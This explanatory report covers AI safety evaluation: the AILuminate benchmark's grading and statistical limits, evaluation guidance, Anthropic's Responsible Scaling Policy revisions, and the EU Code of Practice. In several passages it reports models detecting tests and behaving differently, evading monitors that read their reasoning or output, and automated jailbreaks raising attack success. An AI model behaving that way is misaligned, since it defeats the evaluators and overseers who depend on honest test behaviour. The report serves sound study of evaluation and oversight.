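A compute threshold identifies models for closer scrutiny but doesn't measure how safe they are. One way to measure safety is to send every system the same dangerous requests and count the bad answers. MLCommons, the engineering consortium that works with ISO and IEC's AI committee, does this with AILuminate, a benchmark (a standardised test) for chatbots. AILuminate's grades mostly depend on how other systems perform, whereas China's national standard sets a fixed pass rate but lets each provider write its own questions.

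An open working group developed AILuminate by consensus, with help from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. The contributors include employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, so companies that sell AI helped to write the test, just as they help to write standards at ISO. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defends the benchmark by pointing to the open process and to the outside suppliers who wrote the prompts.

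### What the benchmark tests

AILuminate covers 12 hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as biological or nuclear ones. Five are nonphysical: other crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and unqualified specialist advice, are hazards only in some products.

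A written standard separates acceptable from unacceptable answers for each hazard. A chatbot may describe biological weapons, but an answer that enables, encourages or endorses making one is a violation. The chatbot may give general information that a search engine would find, but may not assemble it into a plan of action. Applying the standard still takes judgement, but it is much more specific than a ban on "serious help".

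Half of the prompts imitate a naive user who asks directly. The other half imitate someone who knows a little about safeguards and might, for example, pretend to be a safety researcher. None imitate an expert who adapts the attack to the model's replies. Each test is one prompt and one answer, so the benchmark cannot detect harm that develops over a long conversation.

MLCommons randomly divided 24,000 English prompts into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can request the practice set, and a tenth of it is public. MLCommons keeps the official set hidden so that nobody can train a model on it. Since both sets come from the same pool, a system should score about the same on each. If a system gave 60 violating answers on the practice set and 180 on the official set, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer would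 probably have trained the system on the practice prompts.

### How other models judge the answers

A group of language models judges the answers, because people would take a long time to read 12,000 of them for every system. MLCommons trained some of the judges on answers labelled by majority vote among three human raters. Using several judges reduces the risk that the verdicts will favour models from one judge's developer. People check a small share of the verdicts. MLCommons keeps the judges' identities and the rule for combining their verdicts secret, because a developer could otherwise build the same judges into its product and block whatever they would flag.

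Judges can miss a violation or flag an acceptable answer. MLCommons tried to minimise misses and accepted a high rate of false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues consider errors by the judges the largest source of uncertainty they observed, large enough for the plausible range of a result to span more than one grade. False alarms matter most for the top grade, which allows violations in at most 0.1% of answers. If, hypothetically, the judges wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable answers, a perfectly safe system would have a measured violation rate of 1%, ten times the limit for that grade.

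The benchmark does not check whether answers are useful, so a chatbot that refused everything could score very well. MLCommons considers such a system possible but an outlier. China's standard addresses this problem with a list of questions a model should answer. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a newer leaderboard, also tests legitimate requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

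### Grades that move with the reference

A system's score, S, is the percentage of its answers that violate the standard. To get most of the grades, MLCommons divides S by the score of a reference system:

relative score = S(system) / S(reference).

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violations in at most 0.1% of answers |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score |
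| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference score |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score |

MLCommons bases the reference on "accessible" systems, which have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. It takes the two that perform best and uses the worse of their scores. At least two systems that anyone can obtain therefore earn "Good" or better, so a developer would struggle to argue that the grade is unattainable.

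MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English results for 15 systems, mostly from 2024. Four were rated "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor", and none was rated "Excellent". Mistral Large received "Fair" on its own and "Good" with a filter on its output, so the grade applies to the whole system, including its filters and settings. MLCommons' policy requires a company that changes the system prompt to describe the changed system as untested.

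A system's grade can also change even if the system stays the same. Suppose the reference score is 2% and a chatbot's score is 1.5%. The chatbot's relative score is 0.75, which is "Good". If better small models lower the reference score to 0.6%, the same chatbot has a relative score of 2.5 and drops to "Fair". Ghosh and colleagues think the reference will improve over time and expectations will rise with it.

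This lets MLCommons keep the same five grade names and multiples through many generations of models, but "Good" does not stand for any fixed level of safety. If a law required a grade of "Good", MLCommons could change the legal limit by updating the reference, and a developer could fall out of compliance without changing its product.

The level of safety needed for a "Good" grade can also be very low. MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble* reports a demonstration of the test in Chinese. "Good" covered violation rates from 16% to 48% for defamation and from 29.8% to 89.5% for indiscriminate weapons, so a system could have given violating answers to most of the weapons prompts and still been "Good". These figures come from an unfinished version of the test run on practice prompts, and acceptable answers wrongly flagged as violations may have inflated them.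 But a finished version would also grade unsafe systems "Good" if the best accessible systems were unsafe.

MLCommons ties every official score to a release of the benchmark and tells companies to label results from retired releases as obsolete. That is probably enough for a buyer comparing this year's chatbots. A regulator would need the underlying percentages too, and for weapons it would probably want a fixed limit.

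### What a run without failures can prove

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the failure rate. If a system fails on a share p of all prompts of a certain kind, the chance that it gets through n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

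Zero failures on 3,000 prompts support only the claim that the system fails on fewer than about one prompt in 1,000.

AILuminate has only 1,000 official prompts for each hazard, so a run with no failures can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, as in China's test. That is three times the rate that "Excellent" allows. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2% would pass all 1,000 prompts about one time in seven. The overall grade is more precise because it uses all 12,000 prompts, but it combines all the hazards, as China's 90% rule does. A system with 11 failures would be rated "Excellent" overall, with a failure rate of 0.09%, even if all 11 were answers about indiscriminate weapons.

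The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. MLCommons allowed its suppliers to write some prompts as variants of others. If 3,000 prompts consisted of 300 ideas in ten versions each, and the system treated all versions of an idea alike, the test would provide only 300 independent results. Zero failures would then indicate a failure rate below about 1%.

### Versions and the link to formal standards

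In mid-2026, MLCommons listed version 1.0 of the safety benchmark, with public results in English and French, and a draft version 0.5 of a separate benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards). The wider family of benchmarks had grown to 59,624 prompts, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reported that 109 models had been benchmarked. Tests for agents are taking longer. MLCommons had promised to announce a timeline for them in 2025. By October 2026 it had a draft list of 25 privacy risks from agents, and Rijo's *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (2026) reported that benchmarks based on the list were due in 2027.

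AILuminate plays a small part in formal standards. MLCommons says that two ISO/IEC documents on testing AI, 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. These citations do not oblige anyone to use the benchmarks. MLCommons is also contributing to 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red-teaming for systems that generate text. Singapore proposed this standard, according to SmartCitiesWorld. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as under development, with a working group draft.

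MLCommons (2026) wants its benchmarks to supply the measurements that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out. For example, a developer could name AILuminate in its test plan and require a "Good" grade for release. The auditor would then check a common test instead of 400 requests the company had written itself. In February 2026, MLCommons announced an assurance programme with private benchmarks and a planned risk label for buyers.

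MLCommons favours much the same division of labour as Roberts and Ziosi. But an ISO standard that lets the developer set the criterion does not determine how many violations are too many, and neither does a grade that changes with the models on the market.

### Why a good score can mislead

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. In a pilot study for MLCommons, some open models that read images appeared safe only because they had misunderstood the requests. A more capable version might understand them and comply. AILuminate's grading of specialist advice has a similar weakness, because a medical answer passes if it includes a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong.

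Comparisons between systems can be invalid too. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that reported gaps in how often attacks succeed against different models are often explained by differences in measurement rather than in the quality of the attacks. It also cites Panfilov and colleagues, who found that frontier models could give deceptive answers that fooled every monitor that relied on reading the output. If a model responds to a weapons request with plausible instructions that don't work, a judge that reads only the text may count a harmless answer as dangerous.

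A valid test can still become saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best models. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, shows how quickly models can approach that point. The best score in the benchmark's paper, which Phan and colleagues published in January 2025, was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model had tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the reported score rose by about 66 percentage points in 22 months, less time than ISO's 24-month schedule.

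Safety tests may saturate at a different speed from Humanity's Last Exam, which measures knowledge and reasoning, but they run into a similar limit. Once most systems fail on fewer than one prompt in 1,000, a hazard test with 1,000 prompts can hardly distinguish between them.

Scores also rise when test questions leak into the training data. AILuminate's official prompts are secret, but MLCommons has to send them to the system under test, which may run on the developer's server. It asks developers not to record the prompts or train on them, and it can ban a system from the benchmark for breaking its rules. Outsiders would have trouble spotting a leak. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that, in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests it used.

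Weak testing makes a model look less capable or safer than it is. In another study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software that repeatedly improved its own attacks. The success rate of a prompt could rise from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often did much worse on another, which suggests that a fixed list of prompts cannot measure resistance to a determined attacker. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly found that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under normal use, but the safety of every model tested fell under jailbreak attempts.

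A user can get a dangerous answer just by trying many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of producing one, 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

The hardest problem to correct is that models increasingly recognise tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding that models distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour between the two. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported more signs than before that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, adding prompts gives a more precise estimate of its behaviour in tests, but its failure rate in ordinary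 use could still be much higher.

### Standardising the method

Several organisations have responded by standardising how to run a test, but not its questions or pass mark. NIST published its guidance on evaluating language models, NIST AI 800-2, as an initial public draft. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, built on that guidance in *Best Practice*, which is meant for outside evaluators who run automated tests.

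The network takes three design principles from NIST AI 800-2: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, and the cost should be manageable. These principles can conflict. For example, giving every model the same prompt makes the conditions equal, but it may understate the ability of a model that needs different instructions to do its best. The network resolves this by always judging outputs in the same way and letting prompts vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do. NIST AI 800-2 also covers issues specific to agents, such as the software around the model and the closed environment in which it runs. The guidance is voluntary because NIST is not a regulator.

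The network's document recommends that evaluators write down what they want to measure before testing, check whether the benchmark is saturated or has leaked, and compare automated judges with human ones on a sample. They should record the model version and settings, keep full logs, and report the uncertainty of the result. They should also read transcripts for signs of cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online.

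Evaluators should divide the questions into three separate sets so that they don't tune a test on the questions that produce its final score. With 1,000 questions, they might use five to explore how the model behaves, 745 to improve the prompts and settings, and 250 for the final result. This protects against inflated scores but makes the result less precise. At a score of around 50%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 250 questions, compared with 3 points with all 1,000. The document calls these proportions a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

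The network's *Best Practice* excludes much of what matters for frontier safety, including red-teaming, tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Going by these exclusions, it would not cover AILuminate. The document also leaves out how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step and still not know whether a score was acceptable.

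The network also has not settled whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice or which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise. It asks evaluators to report when a model says it is being tested, but says that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still a research problem. In February 2026 the members had agreed on principles such as reproducibility and transparency. They were still discussing what information to share and how to extend testing from models to whole systems, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

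### Secret questions and claims that others can check

Government testers can reduce leaks by keeping their questions private. In October 2026 Scale AI published results from DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Experts chose 600 questions about processes that could serve good or bad purposes, and developers are not shown them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 frontier models answered around half of the questions correctly, and the best model about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous.

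Withholding the questions makes a high score less likely to reflect memorised answers. It does not show how much the answers would help a novice, which is what officials most want to know, or set a limit for a safe model. It also prevents other researchers from checking the questions for mistakes. They cannot check AILuminate's official test either, because its prompts, judges and rule for combining verdicts are all secret.

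Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way to keep such material confidential without asking readers to take the result on trust. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require researchers to list every frontier safety claim in their paper, along with its scope, the evidence needed to check it, and how much of that evidence they can share. The rule would apply when a paper argues that a model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate, but not when it only reports a score.

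Suppose researchers argue in a paper that a model is fit for release because it refuses 94% of harmful prompts. Normally, they would publish the prompts, the scoring rules, the code and the exact model version so that others could repeat the test. If publishing the prompts would help attackers, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine them instead. If even that were too dangerous, the researchers could mention the result as background but could not use it to argue for release.

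This last rule is the strongest part of the proposal, since it removes the benefit of secrecy without forcing anyone to publish dangerous material. It could also weaken the case for some tests that most need secrecy, such as those that check whether a model will help with chemical or biological weapons. A reproducible test can still be invalid, because a second team that repeats a badly designed experiment will get the same misleading answer.

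The proposal needs reviewers with secure facilities, and it would bind only people who submit papers to NeurIPS. Developers justify their releases mainly in their own reports, which the conference does not review. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently, but outsiders still could not reproduce the safety findings because of redactions and reliance on internal methods.

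## Anthropic's capability thresholds

AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives bad answers to a fixed set of requests. A developer that wants to prevent a catastrophe also has to work out what its model could help a determined person do, and which safeguards that ability requires. Anthropic was the first company to publish its own rules for this, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Such a document is called a safety framework, and the levels of dangerous ability it defines are called capability thresholds. Anthropic had revised its framework eight times by July 2026, including five times in less than five months.

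### The original logic

The first version, Anthropic (2023), took its structure from the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each "AI Safety Level" (ASL) paired a dangerous capability with safeguards against theft and misuse of the model. Anthropic placed its then-current models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, or if it substantially raised the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model came close to the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

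The testing schedule had a safety margin. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. It aimed to set the warning level at a sixth of the danger level. A model just below the warning level at one test could grow to almost four times that level before the next, which would still be below the danger level. Anthropic would therefore get a warning in time, provided it could tell where the danger level was.

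Anthropic specified a test for autonomy. It listed five sample tasks, each meant to take an expert two to eight hours, and set the threshold at passing half of them. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds in a share p of its attempts has a 1 − (1 − p)^10 chance of passing, so a success rate of only 7% gives it about an even chance. Anthropic was still developing a test and pass mark for biological weapons with outside experts.

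Anthropic's autonomy threshold was more precise than its biological weapons threshold, and it became outdated sooner. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using the autonomy tasks as a trigger for ASL-3 because it had decided that the abilities they measured did not require such strong safeguards. The biological weapons threshold is still in the policy, in a different form.

### Help with biological weapons, 2023 to 2026

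The table follows this threshold through the main revisions. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Version | Ability that calls for stronger safeguards | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Substantially raising the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks | ASL-3 |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | ASL-3, with fewer prescribed measures |
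| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a higher threshold: substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4, not yet defined |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separates known weapons from novel ones and drops radiological and nuclear weapons | ASL-3 as a company commitment, stronger measures as advice to the industry |
| 3.4, July 2026 | For novel weapons: replacing scarce experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | At least ASL-3 strength, covering more uses |

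Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 2.0 (2024) was clearer than the first version about who receives the help and what they do with it. The threshold for novel weapons in version 3.4 (2026) is more detailed still. It describes a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes but lacks an expert of a kind that numbers perhaps a few hundred in the world, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date keeps newer AI out of the comparison group, although recreating the tools of 2023 for a trial must be hard.

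None of the versions quantifies "significantly", so two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold for known weapons.

### When the tests stopped giving an answer

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes the usual ways of testing for such abilities. In a relative assessment, the developer compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it already considers safe. In a bottleneck assessment, it tests for one ability that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory skill. In a threat simulation, the most expensive of the three, novices work through a stand-in for a series of attack steps, with and without the model, and the developer compares their success rates. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* notes that automated tests are quick but often give an incomplete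 picture of a model's abilities, while trials with people take longer and provide better evidence of real risk.

Anthropic used several of these methods to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the company ran trials with novices, tested whether the model could automate work involved in acquiring a pathogen, and measured the model's accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical biology.

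Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy stopped specifying tests in advance, because the company's most accurate tests changed too often and preset ones could miss new risks. Anthropic would instead make a case that each model was far enough below the threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the required safeguards.

A small hypothetical trial shows why this rule matters. Ten of 50 novices complete a set of tasks using only the web, and 14 of another 50 complete them with a model's help. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 17. The model might not help at all, or it might raise the success rate by 25 points. A policy that required proof of danger would allow the release without new safeguards, whereas version 2.0 would require Anthropic to add them.

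Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, which was also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic said it had applied the safeguards as a precaution in cases like this.

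The main safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers and block dangerous content. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also monitors use for signs of attack and pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. The ASL-3 security measures aim to stop criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. The threshold thus worked roughly as its designers intended, even though nobody could say whether the model had crossed it.

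### What the later versions loosened and added

Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold buffer, since the science of testing could not support confident predictions of that kind, and doubled the interval between tests from three months to six. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that under the first version it had finished one round of tests three days late, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and run tests in one domain that were not designed to establish the buffer. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. That may be right, but a breach of a general duty to test as hard as a likely attacker would is much harder to spot than a missed three-month deadline.

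Version 3.0 made a larger change by dropping the general commitment in earlier versions, which Anthropic had described as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately lists recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists are close on known biological weapons, and the company expects to meet both. For novel biological weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, while its recommendations for the industry would probably mean security good enough to stop theft by most states.

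Anthropic has also changed how it takes competitors into account. In 2023 it wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Under the current policy, it can justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. Its board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 2.0 already had an "escape clause" that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

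Version 3.0 also added a duty to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must also keep a public roadmap of safety goals, but the goals are not binding and the company judges for itself whether it has met them. One goal was to find ways around its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with the results of its reward programmes for the biological classifiers.

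Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level of capability have strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

### Broken promises or bad forecasts

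Critics say Anthropic weakened its commitments as they began to constrain it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the company broke promises others had relied on, and so made future agreements between developers and governments harder. He also credits it for announcing the change before it had to break the old policy in practice.

Anthropic says that its early thresholds rested on poor forecasts and that one company cannot bear the burden alone. It found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and governments acted more slowly than it had hoped. An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if a cautious developer stopped, the developers with the weakest safeguards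 would set the pace. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to agree with much of this view. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not have followed, but they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

The timing of the changes fits the critics' account. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. That ability was one of its thresholds, and crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk from models with goals of their own. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later. Version 2.2 also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the month the safeguards took effect, by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason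 was that the main biological threat came from many users getting around the safeguards, rather than from theft by a few employees.

However, timing alone can't settle the matter, because a company would also discover a badly drawn threshold when it got close to it. The direction of the changes is more informative. If the forecasts were simply poor, some corrections should make the policy stricter and others looser. The record on biology is mixed. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a second threshold, but it weakened its commitments for more capable models, which would have cost the most to keep.

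To show that a single company could not meet the higher security levels, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found its top level, SL5, "currently not possible". But Anthropic mainly moved SL4, one level lower, from its own commitments to its advice for the industry. The company could also support its case by publishing what SL4 would cost and how long it would delay a release. If the figures were modest, the critics' account would look much stronger.

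Anthropic's account implies that it would accept the stricter limits if it had a clear lead or if the law bound all its rivals equally. Its behaviour in either situation would be the best evidence for or against that account. Its support for such laws is weaker evidence, since asking for a rule is easier than following one. In March 2026 Williams and Freund thought its lobbying fell short of what its argument required. That November its chief executive set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

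### The first test of the new version

Another threshold, for automated AI research, already has a partial test. Version 3.4 treats AI research as automated if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the pace.

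This threshold is very hard to measure. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. With the ninefold baseline, that is a yearly gain of 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) describes a broader METR study in November that also estimated a factor of about two, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. With a range that wide, the threshold could have been crossed months earlier or still be some way off.

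On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

Anthropic declared a threshold met on the basis of a forecast, which a company trying to avoid its own thresholds would be unlikely to do. This counts against the harsher version of the critics' account. But the declaration also requires less of Anthropic than it once would have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) would have required at least security against theft by states in response to a dramatic acceleration. The current policy instead commits the company to ambitious security research, full logs of its AI development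 and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish promising a report on where the company stands against its policy and what new safety measures it is taking. If Anthropic delayed any of its own work to complete those measures, that would be good evidence for its account.

### Where companies' definitions differ

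Eleven other companies had published similar frameworks by December 2025, when METR compared them. All 12 companies promised deployment safeguards, some form of accountability, and policy updates. Eleven promised to protect their models from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Seven promised to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it. The comparison predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

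The thresholds differ more than one would guess from these counts. METR quotes each company's wording on weapons, and the table lists the lower threshold at three of the companies.

| Company | Who gets help | What the help leads to | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining CBRN weapons and deploying them | Not stated in the threshold |
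| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" from CBRN threats | No generative AI |

A model that helped a novice make a known toxin but not spread it could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's evaluators would need to estimate expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the increase in the chance of success and by the harm from each success. Suppose a model raises the chance of success by one percentage point and each success kills 5,000 people. The model adds 500 expected deaths a year if there are ten attempts a year, but only 50 if there is one. The answer can therefore depend as much on a guess about the number of attempts as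 on any test of the model.

One reason to let definitions vary while the science is young is that if all the companies used the same badly chosen threshold, they would all miss the same danger. But variety also makes companies hard to compare, because "below our threshold" means something different at each one.

### Why safety cases need shared criteria

The same problem affects safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's policy has moved towards them. Version 2.0 drew on safety case methods, and the current version recommends that developers make a "strong argument" instead of following a list of controls, which Anthropic now considers "overly rigid".

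A safety case covering biological weapons might start from the claim that releasing a model will not significantly raise the risk of an attack. Supporting claims might be that classifiers block dangerous answers and that attackers can't steal the model. Each would rest on evidence such as red-teaming results. An outside reviewer can check whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the case leaves out an important route to harm. But the reviewer can judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable only if someone has decided what "significantly" means, what to compare the model with and how certain the developer has to be.

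If each developer makes these decisions for itself, two companies with the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions, each with an argument that is sound given its own decisions. A developer could also choose its definitions after seeing the results. If it declares one model safe under a lenient definition, it can then use a relative assessment to declare the next model safe because that model scores no higher. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that any method that rigorously connects evidence to conclusions may be valid. This leaves room for better methods but gives reviewers few grounds for rejecting a weak case.

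Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Under its policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether an assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic declared that threshold met because of models it expects to build, so it is unclear whether the declaration alone makes outside review compulsory.

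Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and which cases are good enough. It suggests standards bodies and auditors could do this voluntarily until governments take over. Laws such as California's SB 53 already require large developers to publish a framework, but let each developer set its own thresholds.

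## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Safety frameworks such as Anthropic's began as voluntary documents, but EU law now calls for much of what they describe. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (by default, models above the 10^25 compute threshold) to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act gives few details of how to do this, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills them in. Like SB 53, the Code lets each company set its own thresholds, but it also covers how the company tests its models and commits the company to sending the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

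### A code instead of a standard

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. No harmonised standard could have been ready by then, because the first one for high-risk systems took 41 months from the Commission's initial request, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says a code was needed because of this gap.

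Drafting the code took about nine months, as long as ISO's shortest procedure. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics and civil society groups, according to European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties applied. Participants could comment on the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until 30 March, which left the drafters a little over three months to finish.

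Nine of the experts led the safety and security chapter. They included Yoshua Bengio; Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation; and Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the interview study of ISO. Developers help draft standards at ISO and MLCommons, but they could only comment on the text of the code. The code also did not need the national votes that slow formal standards. Instead, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed afterwards that it was adequate.

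### Who signed, and what signing brings

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but they have to show their compliance in some other way.

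The European Commission promises companies that sign the code less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signing does not give them a presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as "unique to harmonised standards", and the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The AI Office could therefore accept that a company had followed the code and still find that it had breached the Act.

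This makes the code less valuable to companies than a harmonised standard. It also makes vague wording less risky for the regulator, because a company cannot shift the burden of proof by interpreting a word like "appropriate" generously.

### The safety and security chapter

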